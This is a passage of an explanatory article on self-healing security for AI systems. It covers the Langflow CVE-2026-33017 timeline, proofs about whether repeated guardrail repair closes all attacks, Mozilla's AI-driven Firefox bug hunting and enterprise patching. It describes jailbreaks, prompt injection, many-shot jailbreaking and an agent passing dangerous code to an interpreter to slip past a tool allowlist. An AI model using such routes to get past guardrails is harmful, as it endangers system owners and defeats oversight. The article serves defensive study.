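# Self-healing security for AI systems: how to keep any vulnerability from being exploited indefinitely

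## What is self-healing security meant to achieve?

Self-healing security is the aim of building computer systems that detect attacks and vulnerabilities, repair themselves, check the repair and keep it. A vulnerability is a property of a system that lets an attacker make it do something its security policy forbids. An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change intended to remove one. Security engineers do not expect to build large systems without vulnerabilities, so the aim is to ensure that none stays exploitable indefinitely.

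AI systems are a difficult case because much of what they contain is not program code. A chatbot or an AI agent (a program in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) consists of a trained model, the filters around it, the software that serves it to users, the tools it may use and the machines it runs on. Attackers can target any of these parts, and the repairs differ greatly from one part to another.

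### Where the idea comes from

The idea came from biology. In 1997 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed computer immune systems, which would learn how a program normally behaves and treat deviations as signs of infection. They monitored the sequence of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. In *From STEM to SEAD* (2007), Locasto, Stavrou and colleagues called this work seminal and used a profile of normal behaviour in their own self-healing prototype.

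In 2003, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM set out a broader aim under the name autonomic computing, in which systems look after themselves while people set the goals. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the vision of a system that detects a compromise, works out what went wrong and repairs itself with no human involved. Practice is still well behind that vision, and Ciocarlie and colleagues note that most deployed systems heal only by restarting a failed process or moving work to another machine after an outage.

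The current form of the idea assumes AI agents that can find and fix flaws in code. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) imagined organisations whose agents find and patch vulnerabilities in running software, even in other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor. They called this the self-healing network and said the whole scenario was speculative. In April 2026, Bruce Schneier described what would have to be true for it to work in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security.

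Some of Schneier's conditions are legal. Vendors currently decide when patches appear, so licences would have to let customers alter the software, and somebody would have to be liable when a customer's patch breaks something. Other conditions are technical. Schneier is less confident that AI systems will patch flaws as easily as they find them, since patching takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole program. Large organisations already delay updates for fear of breaking something, and he suggests that simulated copies of their systems might speed up the testing. Old software is even harder to patch, because much of it has no security team and some of it cannot accept patches at all. For old software, he proposes instead using filters that block attacks before they reach it.

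His last worry is that attackers can manipulate the defending agents themselves, for instance by prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads to make it act against its user's wishes). He is unsure whether anyone will ever solve that problem.

In the same essay, Schneier writes that a defender who finds an exploitable vulnerability can patch the code and deny it to attackers forever. A case from the month before he posted the essay suggests how much has to go right for a patch to do that.

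### One flaw, from introduction to repair

Langflow is an open-source tool for building chatbots and AI agents by joining components on a canvas. An owner can make a workflow public so that anyone with the link can use it without logging in. The server handles these public requests at a web address, or endpoint, that also let visitors send a complete workflow definition of their own. Because workflow components contain Python code, the server would run any code in the visitor's definition. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33017.

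Nobody seems to have published exactly when the flaw entered the code. The release notes for version 1.3.0, reproduced in the scanning company Safety's *Langflow*, list a new feature for publishing flows. By version 1.3.1, around the start of April 2025, the developers were already correcting the public endpoint. The notes for 1.3.0 also list a new login check on code validation, which closed an older hole, CVE-2025-3248. Outsiders had used that hole to run code through a different endpoint. So the developers were adding a new path to the dangerous operation at about the time they closed an old one.

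The person who discovered the new path read the old fix and then looked for the same pattern elsewhere in the code. They reported the flaw to Langflow on 25 February 2026, according to their account on HackerNoon. The maintainers replied on 10 March, merged a fix into the source code the same day, and published an advisory on 16 March. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within about 20 hours of disclosure, according to observations by the security company Sysdig, reported by SC Media.

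At that point a patch existed in the source code, but no official release included it. The vulnerability was therefore not strictly a zero-day, meaning one that has no patch when attackers first use it, but the distinction made very little difference to people running the official package.

Langflow 1.8.2, the newest release at the time, was still vulnerable, although its notes mentioned a fix and public vulnerability databases listed it as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the patch among the release's changes, so they ran the publicly available exploit against it. They reported on 26 March that the exploit worked on both of the standard ways of installing the program. It failed against a development build of the coming version 1.9.0, and they advised users to switch to that build in the meantime. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the entry in the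 US government's vulnerability database, now lists 1.8.2 as affected. Version 1.9.0, which OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives as the fixed version, was released on 14 April, according to the security vendor Penligent.

The exposure window is the time during which a given vulnerability can be exploited on a given system, so it can differ between owners of the same software. An owner who installed the fixed version on the day it came out had been exposed for 48 days after the report, 29 of them after the advisory, plus however many months the flaw had gone unnoticed. Switching to the development build on 26 March would have shortened the window by 19 days. An owner who moved to 1.8.2 and left it there is still exposed, but probably believes the flaw is fixed.

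### The healing loop

Writers on self-healing describe the process as a loop. Locasto and colleagues give it four stages: recognise an attack, orient the system to it by analysis, adapt by constructing a fix, and respond by verifying and deploying that fix. These stages can usefully be split further into monitoring, diagnosis, repair, verification, deployment and retention. An update is a package that delivers one or more patches, and retention means that later updates preserve the protection achieved by earlier ones. Engineers call it a regression when an old fault returns after an update or a working function breaks.

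In the Langflow case, people carried out the decisive steps and made mistakes in two of them. Nobody verified version 1.8.2 until two outsiders did. A year earlier, the developers had misdiagnosed CVE-2025-3248 as a missing login check on one endpoint, when the more general problem was that code from strangers could reach a function that runs code. A login check could not have solved that for the public endpoint, which has to serve people without accounts. The finder proposed that this endpoint stop accepting workflow definitions altogether.

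Another Langflow flaw is similar. The developers had patched a vulnerability in file uploads by checking file names when web requests arrived, but the underlying storage code still accepted any location. Tenable's *CVE-2026-33309* (2026) describes how a logged-in attacker could bypass the check and write files anywhere on the machine. Tenable considers this a failure of defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure is not enough for an attack to succeed.

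Repair also differs from restoration, which returns a running system to a known clean state. Restoration removes the intruder but leaves the flaw in place. If an owner wipes a compromised Langflow 1.8.2 server and restarts it from a clean copy, the attacker's program is gone, but the attacker can break in again a minute later with the same request. Locasto and colleagues criticized the standard response of their day, which was to crash the attacked process, because the fault is still there on restart and the program may lose whatever work it had in memory. Restoring on a regular schedule is still useful, as a later section explains.

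Locasto and colleagues tried to build a system, STEM, that would stop an attack while keeping the server running. STEM treats each function in a program (a self-contained piece of code that returns a result) as a provisional transaction and logs every change the function makes to memory. If the function hits a fault or an attack, STEM can undo those changes and give the rest of the program a manufactured result, ideally one that the program already handles as an ordinary error.

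The danger is that the healing system makes up a result for the function that failed. Suppose an attacker targets the function that decides whether a user may open a confidential file. The attacker's input makes it fail, and the healing system discards the failure and returns a value so the program can continue. If the calling code reads that value as "permitted", the attacker can open the file. A crash would have denied access to everyone, which hurts availability but keeps the file closed. Ciocarlie and colleagues also use an authorization check to argue that continuing past an exploited vulnerability can be worse than stopping.

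Locasto and colleagues reported that their earlier method failed about 12% of the time, and called such shortcomings devastating for programs that handle authentication and authorization. They responded with a repair policy, a set of instructions that guides what healing may do in particular functions. A repair policy can't undo everything. For example, if a program has already sent a message to another machine, restoring the program's memory won't recall the message. Protection also slowed the Apache web server by roughly 73%.

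Ciocarlie and colleagues think AI agents could help because they might act while an attack is still under way and reason about what the particular program was meant to do. This is plausible, but they argue it from the general abilities of agents and report no test of it. They also warn that an agent's output varies from run to run and needs verification, which slows a process that was supposed to be fast.

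### What there is to repair in an AI system

The loop looks different depending on which part of the system has the flaw.

- The model's weights are the numbers that training sets. A typical attack on them is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. There is no faulty line to edit. Developers change the weights by training further, and that can shift the model's behaviour in places they did not intend.
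- Guardrails are filters or classifiers outside the main model that block forbidden inputs or outputs. An operator can add a rule or swap in a retrained classifier and leave the model alone.
- Serving software, such as Langflow, is ordinary code. Its developers patch the source and release an update, and every owner then has to install it.
- Tools and permissions determine what the model can do: run code, read files, send messages. The repair is often to take something away. OSV's *CVE-2026-33873* concerns a Langflow assistant whose server executed Python code written by the model, in a step that appeared only to validate it. Anyone with access who could influence the model's output could potentially run code on the server.
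- Hardware accepts changes least readily. Manufacturers can update firmware, the software built into a device, but not the circuits of a chip already in use. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, discusses a class of processor flaws that came to wide attention in 2018, in which a chip works ahead on instructions it may later discard and leaks secrets in the process. Flaws of the Meltdown type proved tractable, and she contrasts them with those of the Spectre type. Software workarounds exist for chips in use, sometimes at a large cost in speed. The other remedy is a new chip.

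### Three meanings of "healed"

People who say a system should heal itself may be promising quite different things. Suppose flaw *i* becomes exploitable at time *aᵢ* and closes at time *cᵢ*.

Eventual closure means that every flaw closes at some finite time *cᵢ*. Closure by a deadline means that *cᵢ − aᵢ* ≤ *D* for every flaw, with the same limit *D* for all. Absence of open flaws at time *t* means that no flaw has *aᵢ* ≤ *t* < *cᵢ*.

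Requiring every flaw to be closed within a fixed deadline is stricter than requiring each to be closed eventually. If the first flaw takes one day to close, the next two days, the next four and so on, each of them closes but no deadline covers them all. Even when every flaw meets a deadline, the system may never be free of open flaws. If a new flaw appears every 30 days and each takes 45 days to close, every flaw meets a 45-day deadline, but from the first flaw onward an attacker always has at least one to use. And even if a system has no open flaws today, an update tomorrow could introduce one.

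The phrase "exploited indefinitely" fits eventual closure best, since it rules out only flaws that stay open forever. The next section covers theorems on when repeated finding and fixing achieves this. A deadline is more useful to someone running a server, but it needs a starting point. The date a flaw became exploitable is often unknown, as it was with Langflow, so a practical deadline runs from some later event. Langflow's maintainers had a fix in the source code 13 days after the report. The fixed release came 29 days after the advisory and 48 days after the report. Whether they met a 30-day limit depends on which of these intervals one counts.

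An owner can install every available fix and still have open flaws. Version 1.9.0, which owners could finally install on 14 April 2026, fixed CVE-2026-33017 but left the same public endpoint open in at least two other ways. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), published in June, describes another way for strangers to run code through that endpoint, present in every version before 1.9.2. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-13448* describes yet another, which affected versions up to 1.10.1 because a newer check relied on a list of forbidden components that omitted several that can execute code. Neither flaw was on public record when 1.9.0 became available, so even an owner who had done everything right would not have known about them from public sources.

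Langflow later changed its official packages to require sign-in by default, starting with version 1.13, according to its *Release notes*. Automatic login had been the default, and the finder of CVE-2026-33017 had pointed out that it let an attacker obtain an administrator's access and create a public flow to attack. Changing the default shrinks the attack surface, the set of all attacks that a system's inputs, tools and connections make possible. It doesn't remove any particular flaw, but it can offer some protection against flaws that nobody has found yet.

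## Can continued finding and fixing close every vulnerability?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that the makers of a chatbot can't stop all attacks by adding a rule to its guardrails after each successful one, because no finite set of rules is enough. Vassilev works at NIST, the US government's standards institute. His argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

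### Can a fixed set of guardrails stop every attack?

Vassilev's proof follows a version of the theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. It assumes a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only when given a correct proof of it.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it.
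2. Pick a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, it is true that no program of *n* bits or fewer prints *x*.
3. Now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof that no program of *n* bits or fewer prints it.
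4. This search program mentions *n* only once, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits (20 bits for a million). When *n* is large, the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the search program ever printed a prompt, it would be a short program printing something that no short program can print. So it never prints anything, and the checker cannot confirm any of the true statements from step 2.

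Vassilev's proof does not support its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of the shortest program that could print the prompt. A guardrail instead has to determine whether the prompt asks for, say, bomb-making instructions, and the proof leaves open whether a checker could always do that. Step 3 assumes a procedure for telling which prompts are forbidden, and that procedure could itself serve as the filter. A filter that blocks every prompt would also miss no attacks, though it would make the chatbot useless.

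Vassilev extends the theorem to real chatbots, which can read only a limited amount of text at once (their context window). This version is even weaker. In one of its two cases, short programs can print all the forbidden prompts, so the statement is false for each of those prompts. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker rejects a false statement, but in this case he has not found a true statement that the checker misses.

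His practical point, that nobody could test every prompt that fits in a context window, is much better. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of just 100 tokens.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on firmer grounds. It considers agents that write and run programs, and counts a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like some known dangerous program, however different its code looks. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. So a guardrail can block every dangerous program, but only by also blocking some harmless ones.

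Franco and Gershenson also show that a list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. The agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data. Fixed limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but it is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems.

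Each of these results applies to a single guardrail. Even if every guardrail misses some attack, there may be no single attack that gets past every guardrail. Suppose the possible attacks form an infinite list *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …, and the defender's guardrail in round *t* stops only the first *t* of them. Each guardrail misses infinitely many attacks, but every guardrail from round *n* onward stops *x*ₙ. Vassilev himself recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy, since a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones.

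### A model of repeated repair

The example of the growing list comes from Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, who work out when this kind of updating succeeds. (The Stackelberg model of the title is a game about how much a defender should invest, which a later section covers.)

Majumdar and Chavan's attack surface *X* contains *N* attacks. An attack may be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the documents and tools around it. The context matters because the same instruction may be harmless to a plain chatbot but harmful to one that can send email. *D*ₜ is the set of attacks that the defence stops at the start of round *t*, which they call covered. The rest are open. In each round the defender finds some open attacks through automated tests, human testers or real incidents, and updates the defence.

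They make three assumptions:

- Discovery: in every round, whatever happened before, the defender has at least a chance *ε* of finding each open attack, where *ε* is greater than zero.
- Effective repair: the defence covers every attack found in one round by the start of the next.
- Retention: a covered attack stays covered.

The proof starts with a single attack. If the attack is open at the start of a round, it stays open through that round with probability at most 1 − *ε*. Once it is covered, retention keeps it covered. The probability that it is still open after *t* rounds is therefore at most (1 − *ε*)ᵗ. The rounds don't have to be independent, because an open attack has at least an *ε* chance of being covered in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

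Now take all *N* attacks together. The chance that at least one is still open can't exceed the sum of their individual chances. If *T* is the first round at which none are open, then

*P*(*T* > *t*) ≤ *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so with probability 1 the defender closes every attack after some finite number of rounds.

If there are 1,000 attacks and the defender has a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the bound must fall to 0.05 for the defender to be 95% confident that none are left. Majumdar and Chavan use a slightly looser formula that is easier to solve, *t* ≥ ln(*N*/0.05)/*ε*. This gives ln(20,000)/0.01, or about 990.3, so 991 rounds are enough. Solving the original bound directly gives 986.

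In the formula, the number of rounds depends much less on *N* than on *ε*. A million attacks would need only 1,682 rounds with *ε* still at 1%, whereas cutting *ε* to 0.1% with the original 1,000 attacks would need 9,904. But *N* also limits *ε*. If testers can report at most *k* attacks in a round, their chance of finding each one while all are open can't exceed *k*/*N*. A 1% chance for each of 1,000 attacks already means finding ten per round at the start, on average.

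Suppose that 10⁴⁰⁰ of the possible 100-token messages to a language model worked as attacks. No testing system could have a 1% chance per round of finding each of them. The formula's estimate of about 92,400 rounds with *ε* at 1% therefore doesn't apply, even though an automated system might be able to run that many. A defender who repairs one prompt at a time could not fix them all.

### Repairing whole families of attacks

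One repair can stop many attacks. Majumdar and Chavan group attacks that share a cause into families, and assume that finding any attack in a family leads to a repair that stops the whole family.

They compare fixing one attack at a time with fixing a whole family at once, in a simple case where each round tests one of *N* attacks at random. When *k* attacks remain open, a round finds one with probability *k*/*N*, so the next find takes *N*/*k* rounds on average. Closing all of them therefore takes an average of *N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) rounds, or about 7,485 for 1,000 attacks. If those attacks fall into 20 equal families and each fix closes a whole family, *N* becomes 20 and the average drops to about 72 rounds.

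On average, the defender closes half of the attacks in the first 693 of the 7,485 rounds, but the last ten take about 2,929 rounds, including 1,000 for the last one. Even when attacks come in families, a large family can stay open for a long time if testers rarely find any of its members.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a family repair in its Firefox browser, which runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. Researchers had reported several ways to escape the sandbox using prototype pollution. In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes, so an attacker who alters a template can alter the behaviour of every object based on it. Mozilla froze the templates by default instead of fixing each report separately. Mozilla later had AI models search the browser for flaws, and found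 in the logs many attempts to escape by this route that the frozen templates had blocked.

The login check that Langflow's developers added for CVE-2025-3248 was the opposite kind of repair, since it closed only one route.

A family repair is harder to be sure of in a language model, because blocking a malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and there is no obvious list of everything that counts as a paraphrase. The theorem applies only if each repair covers the whole family, or at least has a dependable chance of doing so.

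### What if new attacks keep appearing?

In practice, the attack surface grows as developers add features, connect new tools and lengthen context windows. For example, many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with a long series of demonstrations that steer the model towards forbidden behaviour, and a longer context window lets an attacker include more of them.

Majumdar and Chavan handle this by letting the attack surface grow. Each attack *x* becomes available in some round *a*(*x*), and from then on has at least its own chance *ε*ₓ of being discovered each round. By the earlier argument, the chance that it is still open in round *t* is at most (1 − *ε*ₓ) raised to the power *t* − *a*(*x*). With probability 1, the defender eventually covers every attack. There are only finitely many attacks up to any fixed length, so the defender also covers all of them by some finite round.

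Continued finding and fixing may still leave some attacks open at every moment. Suppose one new attack appears each round, and the defender has exactly a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack. Every attack is eventually closed, and each has a 99% chance of being closed within 459 rounds. But after many rounds, about 100 attacks are open on average, because the expected number approaches 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100. The newest attack is always among them, so an attacker who will accept any way in always has one to look for.

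So the theorem for a growing surface guarantees only that each attack is eventually closed. It gives no time limit that holds for all attacks, since *ε*ₓ can be smaller for each new one. If attacks on longer conversations are harder to find, the time to close each one may keep rising.

### How fast can the search fade?

The chance of discovering a flaw may fall over time, because testers move on to newer code or because the remaining flaws are harder to find with the methods in use. Majumdar and Chavan show that eventual closure is still certain if the chances of discovery add up to infinity across all rounds.

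Suppose the chance of finding a particular flaw is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. If the rounds are numbered from 2, the chance in round *n* is 1/*n*². The chance that the flaw survives through round *n* is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … × (1 − 1/*n*²), which equals (*n* + 1)/(2*n*). After nine rounds (*n* = 10) it is 55%. It approaches 50% but never falls below it, so half of such flaws are never found, even though the defender never stops looking.

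If the chances are 1/*n* instead, the flaw survives with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/*n* after round *n*. This falls to zero, so the defender eventually finds every such flaw. However, the average wait is infinite, because the probabilities of still waiting (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) add up without limit, so this guarantee is almost useless to someone running a server.

These results change slightly if the defender knows only a minimum for each chance. If the minimums add up to infinity, the flaw eventually closes, but if their sum is finite, the flaw may or may not close, because the true chances could be higher.

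The same condition applies when an organization combines several methods, such as automated tests in most rounds and human testers in a few. For each attack, at least one method has to keep contributing enough, but it can be a different method for different attacks. Even a good tool won't contribute enough if the organization runs it too rarely.

Reports of real incidents also count as discoveries, even though the defender learns of these attacks because they worked. This leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the theorem would still hold if every attack succeeded once before the defender fixed the vulnerability.

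### Do the assumptions hold?

Majumdar and Chavan checked the coverage proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, so the doubts are about the assumptions. Majumdar and Chavan do not estimate the discovery chance, the repair rate or the rate of lost repairs for any deployed system, and they call for long-term studies to estimate them.

Discovery is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy. *ε* has to be a minimum for all attacks, so the attack that is hardest to find determines its value. Suppose that testers have a 5% chance per round of finding each of 999 attacks and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one more. After 200 rounds, they have most likely closed all 999, which is 99.9% of the total. They would need about 300,000 rounds to be 95% sure of closing the last one.

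An attacker would prefer that last attack because the defender is unlikely to find it soon. An attacker who searches differently from the defender is also more likely to find it. The defender can't calculate *ε* from past discoveries because its value depends on undiscovered attacks. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that testing with more varied attacks doesn't establish the assumption either.

The assumption that repairs are effective can be relaxed. If a repair works only half the time, *ε* becomes *ε*/2, and the earlier example takes 1,981 rounds instead of 991. This holds only if failed repairs do no damage and the defender keeps looking for the flaw afterwards. A defender who wrongly believes the flaw is fixed may stop looking, as could easily have happened with Langflow 1.8.2.

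It isn't always clear what counts as a successful repair of a trained model. Majumdar and Chavan allow "covered" to mean that an attack's chance of success is below some threshold. If the threshold is one in a thousand, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts could still have up to about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, takes a similar view of training as a repair. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) cite theoretical and experimental work as evidence that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Safety training therefore makes that prompt harder to find but does not remove it. The team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on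 its Phi-3 models. They expect these rounds to raise the cost of an attack but say the work will never be complete. They hope prompt injections will become like buffer overflows, an old class of memory error that still exists but that engineers now largely contain.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that a repair may introduce new risks, which puts the retention of earlier fixes in doubt. Majumdar and Chavan point to research in which further training of a model disrupted its earlier safety training. Even a small rate of loss prevents the defender from closing every attack for good. Suppose that the 1,000 attacks with a 1% chance of discovery from the earlier example each have a 0.1% chance per round of reopening once closed. In the long run, about 91 of them are open at any time. A later section covers how to check for such losses, including a method that Majumdar and Chavan propose.

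### Does real software run out of flaws?

The theorem for a fixed surface implies that a defender who keeps searching the same program should eventually find fewer new flaws. Researchers have debated for two decades whether this happens.

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, examined public vulnerability records in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) and saw no clear evidence that finding flaws was reducing the number left to find. He therefore questioned whether the effort was worthwhile, since publishing a flaw helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet.

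Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied flaws reported over seven and a half years in 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They separated flaws already in the code at the start from those that arrived later, so that they could study something close to a fixed surface. Of the reported flaws, 62% were there from the start. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over time, but progress was slow, and the flaws' median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

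However, a fall in reports doesn't show how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 10% chance of discovery per month, and 1,000 difficult ones, each with a 0.1% chance. Testers find about 11 flaws in the first month. Four years later they find only about one a month because the easy flaws are gone, but 954 of the original 1,100 flaws remain.

Something like this seems to have happened with Firefox. Its developers had fuzzed it for years (fed it huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash), and outsiders could read all of its code. In early 2026, a team at the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model to search it for bugs. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the search led to 22 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including 14 high-severity bugs, and turned up 90 other bugs. Some were kinds of logic errors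 that fuzzing had not uncovered.

Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing tools. In each of many virtual machines, Mozilla gave a model one file, told it that the file contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. The tests made the approach practical. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms, but this system could discard any suspected bug that it failed to reproduce.

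Mozilla used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150 in April. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two of the flaws it described in detail were 15 and 20 years old. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides those 271, the total included 41 bugs reported by outsiders and 111 that Mozilla found internally using this model, other models or older methods.

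Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) uses "zero-day" in a common, loose sense in its headline. Mozilla reserves its top rating, critical, for flaws that are public or that attackers are known to be using, and none of the 271 received it. Mozilla also generally did not build working exploits for the flaws. It treats certain kinds of memory error as exploitable without checking, and even a real high-severity flaw usually has to be combined with others to take over the browser.

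Still, hundreds of flaws had survived years of skilled searching. In the model's terms, the old methods had a very small chance of finding them, and the new method raised that chance. A period with few discoveries before 2026 would have been poor evidence that Firefox had few flaws left.

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will now be able to find them all. It argued that people design software like Firefox in modules they can reason about, so its flaws can't be arbitrarily complex. It also said the model had matched the best human researchers in every category of flaw and had found nothing an elite researcher couldn't have found. If everyone can find bugs easily, attackers lose the advantage of being able to spend months on one. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, went further in a Wired interview quoted in Jacobs's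 *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. He said that, as far as Mozilla could tell, the tools covered the full space of bugs that cause vulnerabilities.

Holley in effect claims that *ε* is greater than zero for every flaw in Firefox. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Mozilla can test the model only against flaws that somebody has found. The results would be the same even if there were flaws that neither the model nor the best researchers could see. In its detailed account, published two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla was more cautious and acknowledged that it had not found all the hidden bugs.

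The claim that Firefox's bugs are "finite" is safer for any one version than for the browser over time. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools improve. HotHardware's *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* also pointed to this footnote. Mozilla's plan to scan each change as it enters the code is sensible because it could catch some new flaws before they reach users. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, replied to Mozilla by arguing for defence in depth, which a later section covers.

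Other projects may be unable to fix the flaws they find. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's overall technology chief, worries that volunteers maintain much of the open-source software the internet depends on, and that many have neither access to these tools nor time to deal with the flaws the tools find. His colleague Holley told Jacobs's readers much the same thing. Flaws that are found but not fixed remain open, and attackers may be able to find them by running the same search.

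There is no sign yet that Firefox is running out of flaws. Mozilla (2026) credited outside researchers with finding several high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox 153 in July, including a sandbox escape. At the end of September, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported more than 100 further fixes across Chrome and Firefox combined. In late October, the Brazilian technology site TecStudio reported 167 fixes in a single release for flaws found with the help of OpenAI's tools (*Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI*, 2026). That figure should be treated with caution unless Mozilla confirms it. If it is right, a different company's models found a large batch of flaws six months after the April search.

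Counts of security fixes can't settle the question. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, confirm that many recent releases contained more security fixes, but Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally instead of grouping them. It has also sped up its release cycle, and some of the flaws may be in new code. A better test would be to apply the fixes to the April code, repeat the April search with the same model and effort, and then try a stronger model. If the repeat search found little and the stronger model found hundreds more flaws, Firefox would have few flaws left that the first model could find, but many that an attacker with a stronger model could.

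## How long do vulnerabilities stay open in practice?

A patch protects a computer only once it is installed. Firefox installs its own updates for most users. Patching is harder for a hospital or bank, which runs thousands of different programs on servers, laptops and specialised equipment, and vulnerabilities there can stay open for months or years after the developers have fixed them.

### How does an organisation install a patch?

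NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (SP 800-40 Rev. 4; Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) advises large organisations to treat patching as routine maintenance.

The work starts with an inventory of every machine and the software on it, down to the packages and libraries inside each program. An owner who doesn't know that a chatbot runs on Langflow will ignore a Langflow advisory. Organisations used to update their inventories with a monthly or quarterly scan, but Souppaya and Scarfone now consider that too slow and want automated tools to update them constantly.

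When a flaw becomes public, an organisation can patch it, switch off the vulnerable feature, isolate the machine, uninstall the program, move to a service whose provider does the patching, or accept the risk. Souppaya and Scarfone think that no organisation has time to study each flaw separately. They suggest sorting machines into groups in advance and giving each group a plan for four situations: a routine patch, an urgent patch, an emergency for which no patch exists yet, and a machine that cannot be patched.

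Before installing a patch, staff schedule it, obtain it, check that it is authentic and test it. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend testing on "canaries", a small set of machines that get the patch first. System administrators might try a large routine update for a few days, and volunteers across the organisation might try it for a few weeks, before everyone else gets it. In an emergency, the canary stage might last minutes or hours.

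Some patches take effect only after someone restarts the program or the machine, so staff need to confirm that an installed patch is working. They also need to keep checking, because the flaw reopens if a user uninstalls the patch, someone restores an old backup that contains the vulnerable version, or a device returns to its factory settings.

### Where do the days go?

An organisation that follows this advice carefully can take a month to deploy a routine patch. Three days with administrators and three weeks with volunteers already add up to 24 days. If a server is allowed to restart only during a monthly maintenance window, a patch that just misses one is delayed by about a month.

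Other delays are outside the owner's control. The developer may need weeks or months to produce a patch. In regulated fields where a failure could injure people, the manufacturer may have to test and certify each update, and an owner who installs it before then may lose the warranty. Some organisations are only allowed to use cryptographic software that has passed government validation, and the newest version may not have passed yet.

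Delays also build on each other. A new patch often requires earlier ones, so an organisation that skipped routine updates has to catch up in the middle of an emergency.

Souppaya and Scarfone describe a long-running conflict between security staff, who want patches installed quickly, and managers, who don't want working systems to break. Managers tend to see an outage from a patch as self-inflicted and an outage from an attack as somebody else's fault. Souppaya and Scarfone argue that an organisation can choose when to risk an outage from a patch but has little control over when an attack causes one. This is a good argument for patching sooner, though a bad update can also do serious damage (see the later section).

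When there is no patch, the organisation can disable the vulnerable feature or isolate the machine from others. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend setting a date to replace each such measure with a proper fix. For machines that can never be patched, they recommend isolating them permanently and regularly reviewing whether they are still worth keeping.

### How long do repairs take?

The best-known recent figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents from October 2024 to November 2025. Verizon tracked repairs of flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used and that have a patch or another mitigation. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full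 fix rose from 32 days to 43.

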